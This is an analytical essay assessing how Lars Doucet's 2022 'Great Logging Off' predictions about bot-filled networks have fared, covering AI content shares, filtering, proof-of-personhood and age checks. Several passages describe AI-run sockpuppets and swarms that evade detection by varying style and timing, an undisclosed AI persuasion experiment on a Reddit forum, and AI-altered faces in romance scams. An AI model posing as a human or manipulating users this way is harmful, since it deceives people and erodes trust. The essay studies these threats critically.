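# How Lars Doucet's "Great Logging Off" prediction has fared since 2022

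## The 2022 essay, its seven predictions and its reception

In *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, Lars Doucet (2022) predicted that people would partly retreat from open online spaces once they could no longer assume that the strangers they met there were human. He called this retreat the "Great Logging Off". Doucet is a game developer and a writer on land economics. He opened the essay by disclosing that the lead investor in his employer, the property-valuation company Geo Land Solutions, was Hydrazine Capital, a fund led by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

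The essay came out in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Doucet argued that cheap chatbots would fill the internet with fake people until it became a "market for lemons", in which nobody can tell good from bad and the good disappears. Many users would then leave for places where they knew who they were talking to. He drew seven predictions from this argument and opened betting markets on them, with a deadline of the end of 2027. Whether each predicted outcome came about is a separate question from whether fake people caused it.

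Fake people were already an old problem in 2022, but Doucet argued that the human labour involved had limited it. A spammer could either send one message a million times, which readers and filters soon learned to recognise, or write carefully to a few victims. With a chatbot, one operator could produce any number of different messages and have the software answer replies in character. Doucet imagined someone opening a thousand sockpuppets (social media accounts whose controller stays hidden) at once, each with a consistent persona that posts mostly about knitting or trout fishing and occasionally about geopolitics. The owner could later have them all push the same opinion. He also imagined online games full of undetectable cheats, and dating apps where most of the women are bots used to take money from men. He thought men who had learned to expect a scam would then turn cold towards real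 women.

Stack Overflow, an open question-and-answer site for programmers, faced a version of the problem that same month. On 6 December the programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted its reasons for banning answers from ChatGPT. The answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and people were posting thousands of them. Finding the errors required some expertise, so the volunteers who checked quality could not keep up. The posters were real people trying out a new tool, so the episode is good evidence of bad content being easy to produce but only indirect evidence of fake people.

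### From used cars to attention

The phrase "market for lemons" comes from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. As the designer Frank Chimero explains it, sellers of used cars know which cars are sound and which are lemons, but buyers don't, so every car sells for a price somewhere in the middle, which benefits anyone selling a lemon.

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose that a sound car, which Doucet calls a plum, is worth $10,000 to a buyer, that a lemon is worth $4,000, and that the two are equally common. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, $7,000, so an owner who wants at least $8,000 for a plum keeps it or sells it privately to a friend who trusts the owner's word. Once all such owners have left the market, only lemons remain and the price drops to $4,000. Buyers willing to pay $10,000 for a plum then never meet the owners who would have sold them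 one for $8,000.

Whether the market survives depends on the starting mix. If plums make up a share *p* of the cars, buyers will pay $4,000 + $6,000*p*, which reaches $8,000 when *p* is two thirds. With fewer plums than that, the market unravels. Real owners also differ in the price they will accept, so they leave in stages. Each departure lowers the price a little and pushes out the next owner, which is the spiral Doucet described.

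He applied the idea to attention, using the telephone as an example. In the early 1990s he would answer any call, because nine times out of ten the caller was someone his family knew. Few people now answer calls from unknown numbers. In this analogy, the caller is the seller, and the person who answers spends time instead of money.

Doucet gave no algebra, but his reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *b* be what a user gains from answering a human and *c* what they lose by answering a bot. If a share *h* of accounts are human, the user's average gain from answering a stranger is *hb* − (1 − *h*)*c*, which is positive only when *h* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*).

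In a forum with 100 humans and 100 bots, the human share is 50%, so everyone who loses more from a bot than they gain from a human stops answering. If 40 people leave for that reason, 60 humans remain among 160 accounts and the share falls to 37.5%. Answering then also stops being worthwhile for people whose loss from a bot is between 0.6 and 1 times their gain from a human. If many users fall in that range, the forum keeps emptying. If few do, it stabilizes with fewer humans. So we can't tell from the lemons argument alone how far a retreat will go, and a network can lose a fifth of its users because of bots without collapsing.

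The argument could fail if bots turn out to be useful or pleasant company. In that case, *c* shrinks towards zero, the threshold shrinks with it, and nobody has a reason to leave.

Doucet also said that people can repair such markets. Buyers can consult a car-history report, choose a certified used car or take the vehicle to a mechanic. Caller ID shows which calls come from known contacts, and phones flag probable spam. The used-car trade is very large. Eugene Wei, in *The end of information asymmetry (except when we want it)*, quotes figures of 40.5 million used cars sold in the United States in 2012, against 14.5 million new ones. The passage he quotes partly credits a 1986 law on odometer fraud, after which sellers could not roll the reading back past the one recorded at an earlier sale.

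That repair works because a car's history is hard to forge. Doucet's sockpuppets have long, innocent posting histories, which fake the very record a wary user would check. He worried that defenders would have to keep improving just to hold their ground, and that enough "market pollution" might still push a network into the spiral.

### The seven predictions

In plain words, Doucet predicted the following.

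1. Big open networks such as Twitter, his "open sea", decline, and their users scatter into separate smaller communities.
2. People put a premium on accounts that belong to verified humans, and platforms increase surveillance to supply them, for instance by demanding passports and driving licences.
3. Private socialising gains in value, above all in invitation-only groups, and so do multiplayer games for small circles of friends.
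4. Offline life comes back into fashion, to the point of fetish.
5. Some people sink deeper into the online world as AI makes new and stronger addictions possible.
6. Cultures that favour family, community and regular face-to-face contact do better than those that live online.
7. Real estate prices continue to rise.

The decline of open networks, the premium on verified humans and the turn to private groups all follow from the lemons argument, but the prediction about addiction does not. Doucet based that prediction on the examples of refined sugar, pornography and video games, and a person can be addicted to an AI product while knowing what it is. Addiction would also increase time online, while an offline revival would reduce it. Average time online could stay the same if some people gave up their phones and others used them constantly, so an average cannot settle either prediction.

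Doucet gave two reasons to expect house prices to rise. People who log off will pay more to live close to one another in dense neighbourhoods with plenty of amenities, and under David Ricardo's law of rent, productivity gains tend to raise the price of land. The second reason doesn't depend on fake accounts, because any technology that raised output would have the same effect. Prices had also been climbing for years, so a further rise would match Doucet's prediction but provide very little evidence that people were logging off.

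Doucet did not claim that the Great Logging Off would become a majority position, and he warned readers that a string of very specific predictions can sound convincing just because they are specific.

He also listed the assumptions behind his predictions. One was that ChatGPT-style systems would become cheaper. He had heard that each chat cost a few cents, and he knew from older anti-spam schemes that even a small charge deters bulk senders. At one cent a message, a million messages cost $10,000. He also assumed that people need human contact to stay happy and sane in the long run, and that AI could not fully replace it. In the formula, the price of these systems determines how many bots there are, while the assumptions about human need keep *b* and *c* from shrinking. The last item on his list was anything he had failed to consider.

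Doucet wrote that many of these things were already under way and that he expected them to accelerate, so every test of the essay has to consider whether they sped up. People had been moving to group chats for ages, and better-off families were already limiting their children's screen time. Yancey Strickler had also noticed the drift. The designer Maggie Appleton describes his "dark forest" theory of the internet, which he put forward in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It borrows from a theory that the universe seems empty because any creature that makes a noise attracts predators. Strickler argued that the public web can likewise feel lifeless, automated and devoid of humans.

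A decline in open networks since 2022 is therefore weak support for Doucet's prediction unless it is steeper than the decline before 2022. Even then, the causes of the decline would need to be separated. Doucet himself mentioned that the conduct of Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, could instead explain any collapse of the site.

### The betting markets

Doucet posted the predictions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the person who poses a question usually decides the answer. In the main market, *How many of my predictions in "Markets for Lemons and the Great Logging Off"*, he promised to judge after five years, in his "sole opinion", how many of the seven were holding up. The deadline is the end of 2027. An undated copy of the page, with readers' comments already two years old, shows 22 traders and an expected score of 4.5 out of seven.

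That number deserves little weight, because only twenty-two people took part in the market and they were betting on Doucet's future verdict, which may be kinder or harsher than another judge's. "Holding up" also has no defined threshold. A reader asked him for separate markets on predictions two to seven, and he added sub-markets with narrower questions, which can resolve differently from the predictions in the main list. His house-price market, for example, requires a rise of at least 25%, whereas the original prediction is only that prices continue to rise. Another of his markets, on AI-run sockpuppet swarms, closed at 85%.

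### Reception

In *Logging off from AI?*, the blogger Doug Belshaw called the essay "interesting and persuasive" and reprinted its questions about fake accounts. He felt there was nothing particularly wrong with having emotional dealings with an AI, but that it made for a solipsistic life and perhaps not a flourishing one. This is close to Doucet's assumption that AI cannot fully replace people, and both men offered their views as intuitions.

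The predictions also interested two Swift Centre forecasters, Ben Goldhaber and Finn Hambly. Goldhaber announced on Twitter that he was hosting an informal session on them with Hambly. The main market's page includes his tweet but no probabilities from the session.

Vincent Bernardi, a commenter on the same page, made the sharpest direct objection. Doucet had written in the essay that addiction would stop large parts of the coming generations from having children, and that humanity would evolve resistance both biologically and culturally. Bernardi offered to bet that nothing in the predictions that depended on natural selection would happen, because human history moves much faster than selection. He doubted that even the Middle Ages had been long enough for selection to change the species. The market's creator replied that this was why the market left those claims out. The creator cited evidence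 that evolution can be quicker than biologists once thought, but granted that cultural change probably swamps it in humans. That concession leaves the sixth prediction as one about competition between cultures, and five years is still a very short time in which to see one culture outdo another.

Scott Alexander answered the same fear at greater length on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His essay responds to another blogger, Philosophy Bear, who expected the wealthy to command armies of bots and also advised people to log off and build connections in real life. It does not mention Doucet, but its worst case is nearly identical to his example of the knitters and anglers: half of a person's online friends are secretly propaganda bots that post good material and occasionally slip in a message. Alexander thought this would happen to a very limited degree or not at all.

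His first reason was that people already filter whom they talk to. As a well-known blogger, he constantly meets strangers who feign friendship to win his support for something, and he blocks out nearly all of them by talking mainly to people he knows or people a community vouches for. Less famous people have sorted themselves into communities with jargon that outsiders find hard to imitate. Technical filters would add to this. Google or Facebook could vouch for accounts with years of normal messages, or sites could charge a fee that a single user could afford but someone running thousands of bots could not. As conditions approached the point where logging off made sense, he argued, platforms would have strong incentives to take draconian measures, and users would have strong incentives to accept them.

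Doucet and Alexander both expected verification, and both disliked what it would do to privacy. But Alexander thought it would keep open networks usable, while Doucet thought the surveillance would itself drive some people into private groups. Whether verification keeps users on open networks or drives them away is a factual question, and a more useful one than whether there are many bots.

Alexander also had doubts about the bot owners' motives. If he learned that a friend he had known for a year was a chatbot working for Pepsi, he would never buy another can, and he expected fear of such a backlash to restrain companies. He thought established institutions would have better propaganda bots than the fringe, and he later added a study, suggested by a reader, in which 83.1% of bot tweets on climate change supported activism. But he expected most bots to be selling cryptocurrency scams, since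 people rarely change their minds on the big political questions even under pressure from friends. This last argument weakens Doucet's case less than Philosophy Bear's, because a user who stops answering strangers for fear of scams has logged off just as much as one who fears propaganda.

A woman Alexander did not know once wrote to him on Facebook, and he was about to block her as obvious spam when she mentioned that she read his blog. They had a good conversation. He conceded that, as chatbots improved, he expected to block such people and to be slower to start friendships or debates with names he did not recognise, which is a small-scale example of the lemons mechanism. He also observed that the better chatbots become as friends and debating partners, the more good they might do, which corresponds to a shrinking *c*.

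Alexander closed with forecasts for 2030. He gave a 95% chance that fewer than one in ten of his readers would report having a good friend of more than a month who turned out to be a chatbot or whom they strongly suspected of being one. He gave an 85% chance that the median reader would guess that at most 5% of the people they follow on Twitter are secretly bots, and a 60% chance that the median guess would be at most 1%. He put 90% on humans writing most of the ten leading politics blogs on the newsletter platform Substack, but only 45% on AI still being unable to write a post as good as one of his better ones. The forecasts about friends and Twitter accounts depend on what readers notice, so a bot that readers didn't suspect would count in Alexander's favour.

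### The dead internet theory

Doucet's essay is easy to confuse with the dead internet theory, the claim that bots produce most of what happens online. An essay from a summer 2023 symposium in The New Atlantis traces the theory's defining statement to a 2021 post on an online forum. According to the theory, the US government and corporations replaced the living internet with an imitation in about 2016, the government to control opinion and the corporations to sell things. The magazine's essayist called the theory a cross between a sincere conspiracy theory and a ghost story, and said it wasn't true, "at least not yet".

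The Prindle Institute's *No Ghosts in the Machine* (2025) points out that the intention makes it a conspiracy theory. The intention also makes the theory very hard to refute, because a believer can dismiss any evidence from the internet as part of the deception. In Doucet's account, spammers, scammers and propagandists each act alone and for ordinary motives, with no overall plan, and the damage is the sum of what they do. The magazine Prospect, which judged that reality had begun to mirror the once unserious theory, describes a similar process in which automated systems produce slop (low-quality AI content in bulk), bot accounts push it up the rankings, and click farms collect the money. Doucet's version also has a deadline, so it can turn out to be wrong.

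The Prindle Institute's article also distinguishes between asking whether a human made a given video or article and asking whether the other party in a conversation is human. Doucet's argument is mostly about conversation. Counts of AI-written articles are evidence about content, but a web full of machine-made text might still have real people in its comment sections.

The New Atlantis essay also predicted what the internet would look like in 2026, and its forecast is a useful alternative to Doucet's. The large platforms would keep bots out with paid memberships, phone numbers and biometric checks, and become isolated clubhouses. Open sites such as Reddit and 4chan would fill up with bots but remain the liveliest places online, partly because they lacked the clubhouses' restrictions and partly because the bots' posts would sometimes be the best available. Enough people would be comfortable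 among the bots to keep these sites in business. The forecast had a precedent in Reddit's early days, when the founders populated the site with fake accounts and real users came because they liked what those accounts posted.

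## Has AI-generated content filled the open internet?

Doucet and the New Atlantis essayist disagreed about whether people would stay on sites full of bots, but both expected the bots to arrive. That depended first on the price of AI output, which has fallen steeply for a given quality since Doucet's essay, when a chat reportedly cost a few cents. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

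Doucet's assumption about cost has held. At the price of one of Luna's exam answers, a million spam messages would cost $400, compared with $10,000 at a cent each. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to market prices, and one of their readers pointed out that investors are covering the AI companies' losses. But a spammer pays the subsidised price, so the subsidy matters to Doucet's argument only if it ends. Another reader argued that finished work also requires retries and human checking, which get cheaper more slowly. Those costs matter much less to someone who can tolerate sending a bad message than to a law firm.

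### Web pages and search

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The search-marketing company Ahrefs detected at least some AI text on 74% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 (*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, 2025). Graphite, which advises companies on search traffic, counted only articles that AI mainly wrote and put their share at 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 (*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*).

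Graphite took its 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors. To measure false positives, the company ran the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and each flagged fewer than 2%. On articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, each detector missed fewer than 2% on average. The share of AI-generated articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and about 50% by early 2025, and it has stayed there since. Graphite suspects it levelled off because publishers found that such articles did badly in search.

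New articles are only a small part of what is online. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) covers English-language pages of every kind and age, including forums and home pages. In July 2026, Pew found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one page in ten. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

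Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, reached a much higher figure for the web as a whole. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Their sample held 5.1 million pages in many languages, and they corrected their estimate for the detectors' errors. In the simplest version of such a correction, if a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages, wrongly flags a share *q* of human pages and flags a share *f* of all pages, the true AI share is (*f* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*). For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 3% of human pages and flags 21.5% of all pages implies a true share of 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated these error rates separately for different languages and kinds of site, partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022.

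Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting raw flags, which include the detector's errors. Still, both teams used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, and their figures differ by more than a factor of two. The exact AI share is therefore uncertain, but it has clearly risen steeply since 2022. Visokay and colleagues also found that the rise has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. A steady flow of new articles, half of them AI-generated, would raise the AI share of the whole web, since most older pages are human-written, but it would not obviously make the rise accelerate. Some of the acceleration may come from pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as small-business sites.

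That would fit with where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the best-connected sites, which include Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors. The two least connected groups accounted for 78.8% of the total increase since the end of 2021. A roofing contractor who uses a chatbot to write an "about us" page is still a real person.

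Search engines also show people a smaller share of AI text than publishers produce. In Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, AI accounts for 14% of the articles that rank in Google, compared with about half of new articles. Part of this gap arises because search results include many pages written before ChatGPT, so even a search engine that ignored quality would show a smaller AI share than that among new articles. The web as a whole is a fairer comparison. The best estimates of its AI share run from 10% to 24%, so search engines look much less effective at filtering out AI text by that measure.

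*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) made a closer comparison by classifying whole websites. It scored 15 pages from each site to reduce the effect of the detector's mistakes on single pages, and wrongly labelled only 0.12% of human-written sites as mostly machine-written. Mostly machine-written sites made up 2.0% of its sample from the archive in late 2022 and 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. Among sites that Microsoft's search engine Bing returned for 10,000 how-to questions, the share was 13.6%. The Bing searches date from 2025, when the archive's share was presumably lower than in 2026, so the true gap between the archive and Bing is probably smaller than 7.3 percentage points. For about two thirds of the questions, the top 20 results included at least one mostly machine-written site.

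Google seems to show a lower share of AI text without targeting it. EMARKETER's *Google's rankings prioritize quality, suggesting AI origins aren't highly important* reports that Ahrefs found no penalty for AI text and that 5.3% of top-ranking pages were entirely AI-generated, though pages with less AI text ranked better. This is encouraging for the lemons argument, since readers looking for a good page need some signal of quality and may not care whether AI wrote it. Chatbots that search the web for their users could weaken that signal. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes simulations by Graphite in which AI search tools that relied on AI-written sources became more and more likely to give the same recommendations.

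### Social feeds and marketplaces

Common Crawl is a poor guide to social media because it collects only publicly accessible pages. Pew Research Center notes that sites requiring a login are likely to be underrepresented. Late in 2025, staff at the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, scrolled through the first 500 short videos it was offered, and classed 104 of them (21%) as AI slop. The account had no viewing history, so the test doesn't show what regular users see, but 21% is still a high rate of exposure. A recommendation system that promotes whatever holds attention can spread slop rather than limit it.

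In September 2023, Amazon limited authors to three new self-published titles a day and began requiring them to tell the company, though not shoppers, when AI had generated a book's text. Three a day still allows more than a thousand books a year, so the cap stops only the most extreme bulk publishing. Fake reviews are more dangerous to a market than fake books, because buyers who can't inspect a product rely on reviews to judge its quality. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. The ban increases the penalties for people who are caught, but it doesn't make well-written fakes easier to spot.

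### Music and the arithmetic of filtering

Music has the widest gap between what people upload and what others consume. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported for the French streaming service Deezer that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 a day, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Yet AI tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, when uploaders commonly used fake plays to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams.

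Deezer's software looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, which people usually can't hear. The company says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the software misses about two in every thousand AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in ten thousand human tracks. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180. Deezer keeps the tracks it catches out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and it credits this for AI music's low share of streams.

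There are reasons to discount that explanation a little. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in the software's success. Streams also include decades of older recordings, almost all made by humans, and a new song by an unknown human band may get very few plays too. On Spotify, Deezer's larger rival, AI bands have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how the music was made, according to The Star. Those listeners were unlikely to notice. In a survey the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97% could not tell which was which.

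The Deezer figures nevertheless show how a service can survive a flood of AI uploads. Unlike buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who face whatever mixture the sellers bring, listeners who rely on recommendations face only what the service lets through. Suppose people upload *r* AI items for every human one, and the service's filter lets through all the human items and a share *m* of the AI items. Users then see *rm* AI items for each human one, so the human share of what they see is 1/(1 + *rm*).

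On Deezer's peak days, *r* is about 1 and *m* is about 0.002, so the recommendations would be 99.8% human. If *r* grew tenfold, they would still be 98% human. With a filter that missed a fifth of AI items, they would be 83% human before that growth and 33% after it. A user who loses as much from an AI item as they gain from a human one would give up once the human share fell below half. With the weaker filter, that would happen when *r* passed 5. So Doucet was right that defenders must keep improving as AI content increases. But a good filter can handle a very large increase, and users' decisions depend on how much of the AI content reaches them.

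If listeners enjoy an AI song as much as a human one, it gives them no reason to leave, and the same is true of bots that are pleasant company. Musicians may still lose income, though.

### Fake people

Filtering is harder in conversation, Doucet's main worry. A song can go unheard in a catalogue until someone recommends it, but a reply or private message often reaches its target directly, from an account with little history to judge.

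The best-known field test took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on members without telling them. Over several months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments addressed only the post itself. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their posting history. The rest came from a model trained on arguments that had already succeeded in the forum.

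Members of Change My View award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. The result shows that fake members could take part in a busy forum for months and persuade other members. It doesn't show that AI argues better than a skilled and motivated person, because the comparison group was ordinary commenters, many of whom presumably didn't put full effort into every comment.

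The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had also posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers answered that the risk of AI manipulation justified the study and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Because people checked each comment, the experiment showed that AI could produce convincing fakes, but not that it could mass-produce them without human labour, as Doucet described.

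*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers, discusses mass production. The researchers define an AI swarm as a group of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. This is almost the same as Doucet's thousand anglers and knitters. Existing defences mostly look for accounts whose activity is suspiciously similar, and a swarm could avoid detection by giving each account its own slang and posting times.

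Most of what the article documents falls short of a swarm. Political deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has duplicated articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them as training data. In the laboratory, language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs. But the article describes only what swarms could or may do inside online communities, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional.

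Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Here too, the amount posted was a poor guide to how much most people saw. Schroeder and colleagues think AI swarms could overcome the cost and slowness of human-run operations, but they report none that has done so.

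Schroeder and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that platforms will clean themselves up, a hope that was part of Scott Alexander's case against Doucet. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in advertising money, and users who can't recognise a sophisticated bot can't punish the platform for hosting it. Platforms would have reason to act if people began to leave in large numbers, but the researchers expect them to reduce fakes to a tolerable level rather than eliminate them. Suspicion can also do damage even when there are few bots. Users may mistake real people for fakes, and some propagandists may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. In terms of the lemons argument, people decide whether to answer a stranger based on the share of users they believe are human, which can be much lower than the true share.

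Criminals have used AI in dating scams. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million. The gang used AI-generated photographs and altered its members' faces on video calls to make them look like attractive women. This defeats the obvious check of asking a new acquaintance for a video call. Here too, the gang still needed people to run the scam, and such a case can't show what share of the women on a dating app are fake, let alone that most are.

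Doucet set up a market on whether highly sophisticated sockpuppet swarms, with accounts aged to look established, would appear before the end of 2025. It drew 72 traders and closed at 85%, but that price isn't evidence that anyone had caught such a swarm. In June 2026, Doucet had still not resolved the market.

### The fakes nobody counts

Failure to catch a sockpuppet is weak evidence that none are present, because a successful one is always counted as a human. Text detectors have a milder form of the same problem. He and Govindan used a free detector that misses text from the newest models, and they describe their shares as lower bounds. A better commercial detector would have cost them over 300 times as much. People also find newer AI images harder to recognise. In a December 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney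 about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance.

Researchers can test a detector on web pages and music of known origin, then correct for its mistakes. Nobody has a comparable sample of undercover personas, because investigators know only about those that failed to stay hidden or that their makers revealed. Doucet's premise has come true for cost and the volume of uploads. It has largely failed on Deezer, where filtering keeps most AI-generated music away from listeners, and it is partly true of search results and, in Kapwing's small test, of video feeds. The available evidence is not enough to determine whether fake people now make up 1% or 30% of the strangers in an open forum.

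## Proving that an account is human or a file is authentic

If every real person in a forum could prove they were real, users could deal with strangers safely without knowing how many were fake, much as a mechanic's inspection protects the buyer of a used car. In *AI*, Doucet named two online equivalents of that inspection. People could move to invitation-only groups whose members they already knew, or big platforms could vet accounts for them. His second prediction, of a premium on verified humans and more surveillance, is mostly about vetting by platforms.

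A signal that someone is human works only while it is hard to fake. In *Who Gets to Be Real Online?*, King (2026) describes job applicants who put deliberate typos in their cover letters to show that no chatbot wrote them. By April 2026, an AI-based browser extension was adding typos to its users' text.

A reliable signal also changes what people infer about everyone who lacks it. If a share *h* of accounts are human, a share *a* of those humans hold a credential, and no bots do, the human share of the accounts without it is *h*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ha*). When half of all accounts are human and 5% of the humans hold the credential, 48.7% of the accounts without it are still human, so lacking it is little reason for suspicion. When 80% of the humans hold it, that figure falls to 16.7%, and anyone who declined to get one starts to look like a bot.

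### World ID

World ID is the best-known proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique living human. Sam Altman, whose fund backed Doucet's employer, co-founded the company behind it. King objects that Altman is "on both sides of the problem" because he also runs OpenAI.

To get the full credential, a person looks into an Orb, a scanner about the size of a football, which checks that it is facing a live human and photographs the irises. According to the developer, Tools for Humanity, the Orb turns the image into a numeric code, sends an encrypted copy of the data to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. The system then compares the new code with those of everyone enrolled, to catch people signing up twice. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company's account that three outside organisations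 make this comparison jointly, on encrypted codes that none of them can read. If the code is new, the person receives a World ID.

The search for duplicates is why the system scans irises rather than faces. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but enrolling a new user means comparing them with everyone already enrolled. If each comparison has a small chance *e* of a false match, the chance of wrongly turning a newcomer away is roughly *N* × *e*, where *N* is the number of people already enrolled. With 18 million enrolled, keeping that chance below 1% requires fewer than one false match in 1.8 billion comparisons. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a chapter of an older white paper, concludes that only irises are distinctive enough to identify duplicates worldwide.

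When the user later signs up for an app, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the user holds a valid World ID without revealing anything else. The app doesn't need the user's name. It also receives a number unique to that person within that app, as WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* explains. A second sign-up would produce the same number, so the app can refuse it. Other apps receive different numbers, so they can't compare records to track someone across the internet.

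WorldDAO concedes that a compromised Orb could in theory issue counterfeit IDs. The foundation in charge could then block every ID from that device, but real people who had used it would have to scan their eyes again. Owners may also sell or lend their IDs. A face check on the phone makes this harder, but WorldDAO recommends it only for low-stakes uses, because an attacker may control the phone and its camera. No scan can stop someone from taking a bribe to vote or post a certain way.

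World ID also can't show who writes the posts, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's text. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* describes a World tool that lets verified humans lend their credentials to AI agents, so that a shop can tell that a real person approved a purchase. World ID is more useful for limiting how many accounts one person can run. Someone who wanted to run Doucet's thousand knitters and anglers on a site that required an Orb scan would have to recruit a thousand people or buy their IDs, which would bring back much of the human labour that chatbots had removed.

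Very few people have signed up so far. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the total at about 17.9 million in April, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. That is around 0.3% of the world's internet users. The company had hoped for a billion. Earlier in the year, Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million users of World's app, so more than half of them had not been verified. The company began laying off staff in June, according to *Точна причина невідома* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which suggested that people may not want to hand over biometric data and that having to visit a scanner in person slows growth. Many early users also received cryptocurrency for being scanned, so probably fewer than 17.9 million people wanted the credential for its own sake.

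Businesses have shown more interest. In October 2026, World announced that Zoom would show a blue badge beside verified participants in video calls, and that financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting World's technology (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). These businesses are worried about fraudsters who use AI to impersonate people, which is close to the cause Doucet had in mind. But a company usually knows whom to expect on a sensitive call, whereas Doucet was concerned with strangers.

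The dating app Tinder is a better test. It offers verified users five free "boosts" that make their profiles more visible, according to the investor newsletter *Prevent Double Human*. The boosts show that Tinder wants people to verify, but not that other users prefer verified profiles, which is what a premium would mean. Badges may also come to mean different things on different sites, because each company decides whether to ask for an Orb scan, an identity document or just a selfie.

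### Paid badges, documents and age checks

Twitter, now X, began selling its blue tick for $8 a month in November 2022, just before Doucet's essay appeared. The tick had previously marked accounts whose identity the company had confirmed. Within days, someone with a paid tick posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the tick misled users into thinking the company had checked who was behind an account.

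Scott Alexander suggested charging fees because they can deter bulk spam, but a payment doesn't prove that an account is human. A thousand badges at $8 a month would cost $8,000 a month, more than a spammer who earns pennies per account could afford but little for the Hong Kong romance gang, which took about $46 million.

Document checks establish more about a person, but King points out that a government ID doesn't prove that its holder has only one account. A platform can look for repeated documents only if it keeps some record of them. Even then, the person who opened the account may have a chatbot do the posting. Reddit requires only the accounts it flags as suspicious to prove that a human runs them before they can post, so most members never face a check. This protects their privacy but misses any sockpuppet that Reddit doesn't flag.

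The largest growth in checks has come from laws to protect children. Since July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography, or certain other material harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. Sites can estimate age from a face scan, check an identity document or ask a bank or mobile operator. The Act also provides for the biggest services to offer adults an optional identity check and a way to filter out unverified users. This provision is much closer to what Doucet described, although its supporters were mainly concerned with anonymous abuse.

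Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger children off or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. They may not make a government ID the only way to prove age. By mid-January 2026, they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

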